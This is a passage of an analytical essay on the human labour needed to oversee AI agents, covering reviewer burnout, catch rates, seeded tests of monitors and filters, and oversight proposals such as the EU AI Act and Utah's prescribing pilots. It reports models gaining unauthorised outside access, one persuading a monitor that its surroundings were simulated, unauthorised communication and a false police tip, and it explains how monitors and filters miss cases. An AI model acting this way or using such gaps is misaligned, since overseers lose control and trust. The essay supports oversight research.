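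Rotation would give reviewers a rest only if they moved to a different kind of work, not just to another queue of flags. Corp-I's pilot and co-pilot swapped between quite different jobs, and the co-pilot sometimes also handled the team's inbox, which received reports of stolen devices and warnings about new threats. A reviewer could spend a few weeks maintaining the monitor, trying to defeat it or investigating serious cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotation for overseers, along with enforced breaks and shifts, but it is a position paper and did not test these measures on reviewers.

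Limits on continuous review help with fatigue, but the evidence for them is more about attention declining within a single session than about burnout, which develops over months. Two hours of reading followed by different work is a reasonable limit, and little is lost if the other work is useful. For people on call, limits on night work matter more, because the burned-out responders worked long hours and slept badly. Anyone who deals with a flag at three in the morning should have the next morning off. Neither kind of rest will help a reviewer who has concluded that the job is pointless.

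### Signs that a reviewer is losing interest

Managers can't rely on staff to tell them about burnout. Mehjabin and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of security practitioners said they were unlikely to report stress or burnout to management. They suggest that people who admit to indifference sound unreliable, whereas exhaustion sounds like the result of hard work. Managers therefore have to notice changes in how a person works, though each change can have an innocent explanation.

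| What changes | What may be wrong | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get faster but the verdicts stay the same | The reviewer no longer reads closely | Better tools or simpler flags |
| The reviewer disagrees with the monitor less often | The reviewer accepts its output out of habit | The monitor has improved |
| The reviewer asks no further questions about serious flags | The reviewer has stopped investigating | The screen now shows the answers |
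| The reviewer escalates anything that takes effort | The reviewer has given up, as Adam did | Missing access or training |
| The reviewer stops suggesting changes to the rules | The reviewer expects no reply | The rules work well |
| The reviewer says the verdicts make no difference | Mental distance | The reviewer is right |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking review times, disagreement and requests for more information, but warns that this is workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know a manager watches their review times can leave a flag open for ten minutes while they do something else. It is safer to look at trends for the whole team, keep the data out of appraisals and treat a change as a reason to talk to people.

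A manager talking to a struggling reviewer should find out whether the person is tired or has stopped believing in the work. The Reddit posts suggest that people often miss the difference. When posters mentioned leaving, the replies usually shifted towards career advice, but the shift was smallest for posters who expressed mental distance from their work, even though this group mentioned leaving most often. An exhausted reviewer may need fewer flags, a colleague on the same shift or a proper holiday. An indifferent reviewer may feel the same after a holiday, so the manager could ask which flags seem pointless and then remove or change some of them.

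## Measuring whether review works

A manager who notices that a reviewer has lost interest still does not know how many dangerous actions the team is missing. SOC managers have the same difficulty. The managers Kokulu and colleagues interviewed relied mostly on counts and times, such as the number of incidents, the number of tickets each analyst handled and the average time to respond to an attack. The only quality measures they mentioned were severity grades.

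The researchers conclude that such numbers do not measure success, because events differ so much in severity and consequences. Half of the analysts considered their SOC's metrics inefficient, but only 10% of the managers did. This was the second-largest disagreement in the study, after one about automation. One analyst complained that event counts include false positives and serve to make a SOC look as if it is improving.

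The paper covers only 18 interviewees, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The 10% may also understate managers' doubts, since the paper quotes two managers who criticised their metrics. One said that numbers "do not necessarily tell you anything". The other's SOC detected incidents and then waited for other teams to deal with them, which made some of its figures inaccurate.

A third manager had 30 minutes to contain the most urgent attacks and 48 hours for the least urgent. His SOC met these limits 87% of the time, but he wanted to be faster. The 87% covers only attacks that the SOC noticed, so it does not fall when an analyst misses one.

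### Goals and rankings at a student-run SOC

In *Mismatched SOCs* (2025), Gwavava and Morin studied a university SOC with 11 part-time student analysts. They interviewed the SOC manager and the university's chief information security officer, and drew nine expectations from their answers, including curiosity, clear communication and willingness to help colleagues. The manager then scored every student on all nine. Separately, the researchers ranked the students on four common metrics: average time to close a ticket, number of tickets closed, severity of those tickets and time spent on false positives.

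Of the leaders' goals, the manager scored the students highest on accountability and lowest on technical skill. The metrics gave almost no indication of who met the goals. Only one student held the same place in the metrics ranking and the manager's ranking, coming first in both. The two students with the worst metrics came second and fourth in the manager's ranking, while a student who tied for second on the metrics came ninth. Across all 11 students, the correlation between the two rankings is close to zero.

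Part of the problem is that time to close a ticket and time spent on false positives ranked the students in exactly the same order, so the combined ranking counted speed twice. The fastest student was eighth in tickets closed and ninth in severe tickets, and Gwavava and Morin suggest that this student may have chosen easy tickets. The student who led in both total and severe tickets was eighth in speed.

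The manager's ranking is also an unreliable measure of success, because it is one person's opinion and neither ranking records whether a student missed an attack. The researchers argue that metrics give analysts a reason to neglect the SOC's goals. But they did not ask the students how they understood those goals, or show that anyone had changed their behaviour to improve a score.

### How a closure target rewards quick dismissal

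Suppose a reviewer in the 27-person team from the staffing example has to close 150 flags a week, which takes 25 hours at ten minutes each. One week, three of the flags are force-pushes that may have overwritten other people's work. Checking one properly takes two hours, because the reviewer has to question the user and the other people who use the branch. A reviewer who checks all three properly has 19 hours left for the rest, closes 117 flags and misses the target by 33. A colleague who dismisses each of the three after ten minutes closes all 150.

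The colleague will probably also be right. Even if one in 20 such force-pushes did real damage, dismissing all three would be correct 86% of the time. When a dismissal is wrong, the owner of the lost work may not notice for weeks, and perhaps nobody will connect the loss to the flag. A careless reviewer therefore rarely faces consequences, while a careful one misses the target every time a difficult case comes up.

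Measuring accuracy instead would not help. About one flag in 480 is dangerous in that example, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.8% of the time. The useful figure is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that reviewers recognise as dangerous. Ticket counts are still useful for planning staff numbers, but an employer can collect them for the whole team. Individual targets are unnecessary for this and also damage morale.

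### Why a clean record proves little

A company can't calculate a catch rate without knowing how many dangerous actions there were, including those its reviewers missed. Suppose four dangerous actions a year reach a team that recognises only one in five. The chance that the team misses all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and its record for that year would then look the same as that of a team whose agents had done nothing wrong.

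SOCs also miss attacks without knowing it, but outsiders sometimes tell them. Target, for example, investigated its breach after the Department of Justice contacted it. An agent's mistake may harm nobody outside the company, and if it subtly spoils a piece of research, perhaps nobody will ever report it.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that neither its monitor nor its employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage it feared. That is mildly reassuring, but the monitor checked only part of the activity, and Anthropic would have reported the same result if a well-hidden case had escaped notice.

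Sometimes a monitor records no flags because it is switched off. Between May 2025 and April 2026, a setting at Anthropic turned off its filters against biological-weapons requests for the contractors who give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the same setting also stopped flags from being recorded, so none reached a reviewer. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. These filters monitored people, but a monitor for agents could fail in the same way. A team should therefore report how many actions its monitor checked alongside the number of flags, and investigate any unexpected absence of flags.

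### How many seeded tests a team needs

If real cases are too rare to measure a team's performance, the company can plant a known number and calculate what share the reviewers catch. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see.

A few cases are not enough. If a team's true catch rate is p, the chance that it catches exactly k of n planted cases is:

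C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. The formula assumes that the cases are independent.

Suppose the company plants five cases and sets a pass mark of four. A team with a true catch rate of 50% catches exactly four with probability 5 × 0.5⁵ and all five with probability 0.5⁵, so it would pass 19% of the time. A team with a catch rate of 80% would fail 26% of the time.

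| Planted cases | Pass mark | Chance that a 50% team passes | Chance that an 80% team fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 26% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |
| 30 | 20 | 5% | 3% |

Twenty cases give a rough answer, and 30 give a fairly reliable one, but distinguishing a team that scores 70% from one that scores 80% would take around 200.

It is better to test the team as a whole than to test each reviewer separately. Thirty tests at ten minutes each would take the 27-person team only five hours of reviewing, plus the time someone spends preparing them. Measuring each reviewer with the same reliability would take 810 tests. About 100 real dangerous flags would arrive over three months, so if the company ran all 810 tests in that time, reviewers would see about eight fake cases for every real one.

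The company also has to decide where to plant the cases. Putting them directly into the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers, whereas putting them into the agents' ordinary traffic tests the monitor and the filters as well. The second option requires a log of where each missed case was dropped. The cases should vary, because 30 versions of the same deletion would show only whether reviewers recognise that deletion.

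Reviewers may learn to spot the tests. An invented session might mention employees who don't exist or files that nobody owns, and a reviewer who looks up the owner will see at once that the session is fake. A real session with one altered step is more convincing. The user named in it needs to know about the test, because a good reviewer will ask that person what happened.

A more serious risk is that reviewers start to mistake real cases for tests. A reviewer who has found several planted deletions may assume the next one is planted too, and wait for the announcement instead of pausing the agent. Reviewers should treat every flag as real until they have acted on it, and be told immediately afterwards if it was a test. Someone outside the team should keep the list of planted cases and be reachable at all times, so that nobody shuts down a live system because of a test.

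### What Anthropic's tests of its monitor covered

In February 2026, Anthropic described an early evaluation of the monitor it used on employees' coding agents. The monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic records of agents carrying out subtle attacks. It did better on three smaller sets, and caught all five real sessions that staff had altered by hand.

With 187 cases, chance could plausibly move the 91% by only about four percentage points in either direction. The larger uncertainty is the filter that came after the monitor, which Anthropic had not tested. If that filter had kept only half of the real cases it received, about 46% of all real cases would have reached a human reviewer.

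By April, Anthropic had run a small seeded test of a filter that discards 95% of the flags it receives. The company took five transcripts of attacks that people had staged in an internal exercise and inserted them into a day's traffic. The filter kept four of the five. As the table above shows, a filter that keeps only half of the real cases would do at least that well about one time in five.

The company had not run a similar test on the filter behind its other monitor. It also changed its filters regularly without checking how many real cases the new versions filtered out. The system brought several of the most important dangerous actions to researchers' attention, but two real incidents that the monitor had flagged never reached a person this way. Testing a filter takes no human time, so a company could rerun a large set of planted cases after every change.

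In September, Anthropic reported a harder test of its after-the-fact monitor. Staff replayed three real incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The monitor would have caught two of them but missed the one that worried the company most. In that case the model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. It would probably also have missed one of the other two incidents if the model had not noticed and described the harm it had caused.

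Three incidents are too few to estimate a catch rate, but they revealed a weakness in the monitor despite its high scores on synthetic cases. Anthropic also found that the blocking monitors it had built since the incidents reliably caught this behaviour, but this is weaker evidence because the company designed them with this kind of behaviour in mind.

None of these tests measured how well the human reviewers at the end of the process performed. Anthropic has found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags about its training environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, but it has not said how often reviewers made this mistake.

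### What GovAI wants companies to report

GovAI argues that outsiders cannot judge Anthropic's or OpenAI's after-the-fact monitoring from what the companies have published. It criticises Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks then pass the later filters and reach a person. Anthropic's test with five transcripts only begins to address this. OpenAI reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently, but GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

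It recommends that companies report four figures:

| Figure | What it would tell outsiders |
|---|---|
| Share of model outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | Where agents could act without anyone checking |
| Share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review | How many cases the monitor and filters lose together |
| Share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | How many cases people wrongly dismiss |
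| Time between an attack and its detection | How long an agent could continue to do damage |

GovAI's fifth recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks resemble those a real model might attempt. Otherwise the results would be weak evidence of how well the filters and reviewers handle real cases.

Multiplying the three shares gives a rough overall catch rate, but this will be too high if dangerous actions are concentrated in the traffic the company monitors least.

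A misaligned model could use published coverage figures to learn where it is least likely to be caught. Anthropic publishes its sampling rates but, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, leaves specific weaknesses out of the public version to keep them out of search results and training data. This is a reasonable compromise if someone independent can read the full version.

### Time to detection

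Time to detection should run from the dangerous action to the moment a person recognises it. If a company measures from when a flag appears, it leaves out every action that never raised one. The company should separately record how long the case then waited for somebody with the authority to act. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, most of the delay came after a reviewer had opened the case.

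Anthropic's 2026 search for past incidents shows how long detection can take. Its July review, described earlier, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which had happened in January. Staff came across that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic says it had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

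The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At ten minutes each, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read the 9.2 million transcripts.

The four known incidents worked somewhat like seeded tests of the search. A search that finds only half of such cases would find all four 6% of the time, but one that finds 80% would do so 41% of the time. Even these figures make the test look stronger than it was, because all four incidents came from exercises built by the same outside partner and probably resembled one another. The search was also designed to find unauthorised internet access, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

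Anthropic made its own record worse by searching further. It found an incident with a detection delay of about seven months, which would not have appeared in the statistics if the company had stopped in July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it. A company that wants a low average time to detection therefore has a reason not to search old records. Companies should publish how much they searched and how they discovered each incident, so that readers can judge whether a good result reflects thorough searching or luck.

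On 2 September, before Anthropic had disclosed the January incident, US Congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to the company about the first three incidents. The earliest had gone undetected for about three months, and he saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. He asked whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He had asked about this in August, and wrote that the company's reply had not addressed it.

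Casar also noted that a team at OpenAI had seen unauthorised communication by its models in late May, but that nobody had escalated it as significant. A company therefore needs to name a reviewer for each log and someone for that reviewer to call. It can test both by planting a case in the log and timing how long it takes to reach the right person.

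## Checking an oversight proposal for the labour it assumes

Congressman Casar wanted to know who, if anyone, reviewed a set of logs. The same question applies to any plan to have people oversee AI. Most plans describe what a person should be able to do, but not how much time it would take. A company can adopt a strict-sounding plan and then find that it doesn't have enough staff to carry it out, or that reviewers have only thirty seconds for each decision.

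The SOC studies suggest six questions:

1. How many cases will each person handle? Multiply the cases per week by the hours each one takes, then divide by the 25 or so hours a week that an employee can spend reviewing.
2. How rare are the true cases? People overlook rare targets, and a team that finds nothing for a year may have missed everything.
3. Where will the skilled people come from? Some employers are cutting the entry-level jobs in which such people used to learn.
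4. What can they see, and what can they stop? Many analysts could see an attack but had no authority to block it.
5. How fast must they act? If somebody has to respond within minutes at any hour, each position takes about five employees.
6. How long will they stay in the job? A reviewer needs weeks of training, and monotonous work drives people out or makes them stop paying attention.

The answers matter as much for a law as for a company's own working habits.

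### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. An agent that screens applicants is probably high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent usually won't be.

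These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The current official text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and halt it "in a safe state". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

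On the fourth question, these provisions are better than what many SOC analysts had. An overseer whose manager refuses them access or ignores their objections can point to a legal duty. The provisions are weak on time, because neither article limits how many cases one person may handle. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources" (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*).

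Suppose an agent ranks 1,500 job applications a week and the company assigns one overseer, who has 25 hours for the task, or one minute per application. Spending five minutes on each would take five overseers. With only one, the company could still show a regulator a competent, trained employee with full authority to overrule the agent, but that person would have time to do little except agree with it. According to IAPP, many deployers have prepared even less and assume that pointing to an organisational chart will be enough.

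Article 14's remedy for people's tendency to rely too much on automated output is that overseers should be able to "remain aware" of it, but awareness doesn't give them more time for each case. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment knew they were being evaluated and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

The article specifies how many people must check a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If a company gets 300 matches a week and each check takes four minutes, the second check raises the weekly work from 20 hours to 40. The second check is most useful if the person doing it can't see the first person's verdict. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where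 a wrong match can do great harm.

Regulators could fix much of this without new legislation. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks", and "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to do the job. A regulator could therefore ask a deployer how many cases it expects each week, how many minutes it allows for each, how many people work each shift and what results its seeded tests produced. Deployers can use the postponement to run their systems for a month and measure the first two figures.

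### Nadella's emergency brake

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, published a post on how companies should contain advanced AI models. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he argued for treating a model like a powerful insider, who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He wrote that an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) reports that the post followed a series of incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI.

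A brake is worth having because it works whether an agent is misaligned, hijacked or merely confused, and the person using it does not need to know which. Nadella also wants the controls to sit outside the model, so that a company does not have to rely on the model's cooperation or its maker's assurances. Deciding in advance who may stop an agent could prevent delays like the one at OpenAI, which lasted two and a half hours.

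The word "always" makes the proposal expensive. An on-call engineer costs much less than staffing a desk day and night and would arguably satisfy Nadella's wording, but would be asleep for part of the time. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 180 actions in the 15 minutes the engineer might need to wake up and log in.

The proposal is most likely to fail at detection, because even a person at a desk can use the brake only after learning that something is wrong. Some harm also happens in a single step. In one incident that Deccan Chronicle mentions, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case. Pausing the model a minute later would not have withdrawn the tip.

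Nadella's other principles help with detection, but they need labour too. He wants every meaningful action to leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence". If a company's agents take a million actions a week, skimming the evidence at five seconds per action would take about 1,400 hours, the work of 56 people. Software will have to read most of it, and people will read it mainly when they investigate something. Constantin reports another principle, that no model should check its own work, so a company should use a different model as the monitor.

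The brake would be far more useful if the monitor applied it and a person then decided whether the agent could resume. The agent would do no further damage while it waited, so the on-call engineer could take 15 minutes to respond without much risk. The company would have to reserve automatic pauses for a few severe kinds of flag. In the earlier example with 4,000 false positives a week, pausing agents for even 1% of them would mean 40 pauses. If agents work evenly around the clock, about 30 of those would fall outside a 40-hour office week, or more than four a day. Nobody could stay on call for long at that rate. The company would have to pause agents for fewer kinds of flag, leave most paused agents until morning or pay for a night shift.

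### Utah's prescribing pilots

The most carefully specified example is in Utah, where Nolla Health began a one-year pilot on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments. Human review decreases in three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which bases its description on the company's announcement.

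For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes without prior approval, and a physician checks all of its decisions afterwards, at least once a week. Once the pilot reaches the third stage, a physician reads only a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving an escalation or a side effect. To move up a stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

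Other accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. A weekly sample could reveal a fault up to three weeks sooner than a monthly one, but the labour depends on the size of the sample rather than its frequency.

The table shows how quickly that labour falls. It assumes that a physician spends five minutes on each review and costs $150 an hour.

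| Stage | Reviews per 1,000 prescriptions | Physician hours | Cost per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two physicians approve beforehand | 2,000 | 167 | $25.00 |
| One physician reviews afterwards | 1,000 | 83 | $12.50 |
| 10% sample | 100 | 8 | $1.25 |

Patients pay from $4.99 a month for the app. On these assumptions, one prescription in the first stage uses up five months of a patient's subscription, so the business probably works only if the pilot reaches the third stage.

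Reaching that point may take longer than planned. The company Doctronic runs an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, with physicians reviewing the decisions.

The 10% sample also leaves out the cases that the system escalates. Doctronic's system declined to renew 28% of prescriptions and passed those cases to a physician, who judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious. If Nolla's system escalated as often, physicians in the third stage would have to review 280 escalated cases per 1,000 plus a tenth of the rest, or about 350. That would take 29 hours instead of eight. Acne cases may need fewer escalations, but the company should still plan for them.

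On-call cover could require the most labour. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients in the pilot can reach a clinician at any hour, so somebody has to cover nights even if no review takes place then.

The last stage, which checks a 10% sample, would probably catch a common fault within a few months but could miss a rare one. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians recognise every error they see. A fault that affects one prescription in 100 would produce ten errors a month, and the chance that at least one falls in the sample is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, rising to 96% after three months. A fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing in any month's sample. The first two stages last at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months for the third. Over that time, the chance of catching the rarer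 fault is 61%, or 37% if physicians recognise such an error only half the time.

The earlier stages would probably not have caught the rarer fault either. According to KSL, they cover about 600 patients, and a fault that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 45% chance of appearing in a group that size. To catch faults that rare, the pilot depends mainly on patients, who answer weekly check-ins and see a clinician if they don't improve. This should work for a rash or a useless cream, but it would work badly for something the patient doesn't notice, such as a suspicious mole that the system didn't flag in a photograph.

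In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objects to pilots of this type because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That accurately describes the third stage, but a physician who approved acne creams all day would not necessarily be a better safeguard, because the work would be monotonous and errors would be rare. For a low-risk treatment with a short list of options, reviewing fewer cases properly is a reasonable trade-off.

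Using agreement with physicians as the main test of safety is harder to defend. In Doctronic's pilot, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. When the first physician did not approve a renewal, a second reviewed it, and counting approvals by either physician raised the figure to 97%. Because the second physician reviewed only cases that the first had not approved, this procedure could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second review of some approved cases might have found new disagreements.

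A target above the level at which physicians agree with each other can reward reviewers for going along with the system. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a third company, Legion, to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 psychiatric renewals and more than 99% on the next 1,000. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides about Doctronic's pilot, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If that rate is around 91%, a human physician would fail Legion's test, although Legion's narrower list of drugs may produce fewer disagreements.

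The reviewers also often have ties to the company. Doctronic's own physicians produced its results, although the state has since begun an independent review. ASCO AI in Oncology notes that Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing its pilot.

A better test would have outside physicians decide some cases before they see the AI's recommendation. The company could also submit invented patients with known conditions, including a few whom the system should refuse to treat. The system should return to the second stage whenever the company changes the model or adds a kind of treatment. KSL reports that Nolla is exploring birth control, and an agreement rate on acne creams would be very weak evidence that the system can prescribe it well.

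Someone at the state also has to read the results. Each company sends monthly reports, and according to the slides, about 40 new pilot proposals are awaiting evaluation. State staff asked the medical licensing board for help evaluating them. If the state approved them all, its staff would receive about 480 reports a year from these pilots.

Companies could introduce agents in the same three stages. Staff would first have to approve a new agent's important actions, then review every finished job in full, and finally review only a sample of finished jobs. Companies would probably have to repeat the first two stages fairly often, since new models arrive every few months.

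### One worker with many agents

Many employers hope that each worker will supervise several agents at once. Few have written this down as an oversight policy, but it becomes their policy when workers are the only people who see what their agents do. The engineer with 2,425 Claude Code sessions could not have watched most of them.

Researchers studied a similar problem with robots in the early 2000s. A group at Brigham Young University in Utah, including Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and Jacob Crandall, wanted to know how many robots one person could control. They called this number fan-out and estimated it with a short formula:

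fan-out = (time a robot runs unattended ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

Fan-out depends on how long a robot can work acceptably while the person ignores it, and how long the person then takes to get it going again. If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5. While the person deals with one agent, the other four keep running, and one of them needs attention each time the person becomes free. The "+ 1" counts the agent the person is dealing with.

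Real agents need attention at less regular intervals. If both times vary at random around those averages, each of the five agents waits about six minutes each time it needs attention. With three agents, the wait falls to about two minutes and the worker is free nearly half the time. Mary Cummings and colleagues, who studied drone operators, later added waiting time to the formula for this reason. An agent does no harm while it waits, but a worker with several idle agents has a motive to approve things quickly.

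The best argument for this arrangement is that the worker already knows what each agent should be doing, while a dedicated reviewer has to find out. Better software can also let one worker supervise more agents. If each agent ran for 180 minutes between interruptions instead of 20, the ninefold increase that Anthropic reports for auto mode, and each interruption still took five minutes, one worker could supervise 37 agents.

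That number depends on how the worker spends the five minutes. The table assumes that an agent takes three actions a minute and that the worker can skim each one in five seconds.

| What the worker does each time | Fan-out after 20 minutes unattended | Fan-out after 180 minutes unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the agent's question (5 minutes) | 5 | 37 |
| Checks the finished result (10 minutes) | 3 | 19 |
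| Skims every action | 5 | 5 |

An agent that runs nine times as long leaves nine times as many actions to read, so a worker who reads them all can never supervise more than five agents, however independent they become. With each agent beyond the fifth, the worker reads a smaller share of what the agents do. This can be sensible when the result is easy to check, such as a web page that either displays correctly or doesn't, but it is risky when an agent could have changed something that the result does not show.

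The formula is most likely to fail because it assumes that the worker knows when an agent needs attention. A robot that loses its way usually stops or drives visibly in the wrong direction, but an agent that has misread an instruction may carry on for three hours and then report success. The developers in the interviews described earlier rarely watched their agents run, which suggests that few people would notice sooner. A worker with 37 agents will also have trouble remembering what they asked the twelfth one to do, and so will gradually lose their advantage over an outside reviewer.

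An employer can limit the number of unchecked jobs instead of the number of agents. For example, a worker with three finished jobs waiting for a check could not start another agent until they had checked one. The number of agents then depends on how long checking takes, so a worker can run more agents when the work is easy to check. Agents started by other agents should count towards the limit. To find a realistic fan-out, the employer should time some checks from start to finish, including the minutes a worker spends remembering the task, and stay well below the number the formula gives. Irreversible actions should still need separate approval.

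The employer should also ask who will supervise these agents in five years. People who delegate all their work may lose the knowledge they need to check it, and newcomers may never gain that knowledge.

### A few transcripts for an expert

Anthropic's internal monitoring, which ends with a researcher reading about 50 full transcripts a week, needs the least labour of all. It avoids most of the staffing problems found in SOCs because the researcher has varied and interesting cases, enough time for each one and probably enough standing in the company to get a response.

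The proposal's weakness is that the filter choosing the transcripts has barely been tested. It could miss a whole kind of misconduct, which the expert would then never see. The 50 transcripts also can't be used to estimate how common misconduct is, because the filter picked them for looking suspicious.

The obvious fix is to have the expert read some discarded flags too, but this works slowly. The monitor at the company described earlier produces about 4,000 flags a week, eight of them true. Suppose a filter passes on 50 flags and wrongly discards four of the true ones. An expert who also read 50 random discards each week would spend another eight hours doing so and find a true case about once every 20 weeks.

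The company could answer the question much sooner by planting known cases. If it put 30 through the filter and only about 15 came out, it would know within a day, without any expert reading, that the filter was losing about half of them. Reading discards is still worth an hour or two a week, because it can reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to plant.

Relying on one expert is also a risk. After a year, the expert will know what normal behaviour looks like and which oddities turned out to matter, but much of this knowledge will be tacit, and the company will lose it when they leave. A second expert should read ten of the same transcripts each week without seeing the first expert's verdicts. This takes less than two hours, shows the company how far the experts agree, and means somebody can take over during holidays.

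### Verdicts on the five proposals

None of the five proposals deals with how long people will stay in the job, so the table leaves out that question.

| Proposal | Questions it answers best | Largest gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | What overseers can see and stop | Cases per person | Sound duties that a company could meet on paper with too few people; regulators should ask for the workload |
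| Nadella's emergency brake | Who can stop a model, and when | How that person finds out in time | Worth adopting if the monitor can pause the agent first |
| Utah's acne pilot | Share of cases reviewed, and who reviews them | Rare errors that patients don't notice | The best specified of the five; suitable for low-risk work, with outside reviewers and a return to full review after major changes |
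| One worker with many agents | Who knows what the agent should be doing | How much of each agent's work anyone checks | Acceptable where results are quick to check, with a limit on unchecked jobs |
| Expert reading after AI filtering | Cases per person, and source of skill | Real cases that the filter discards | Good for learning how agents misbehave; a weak safeguard until the company has tested the filter |
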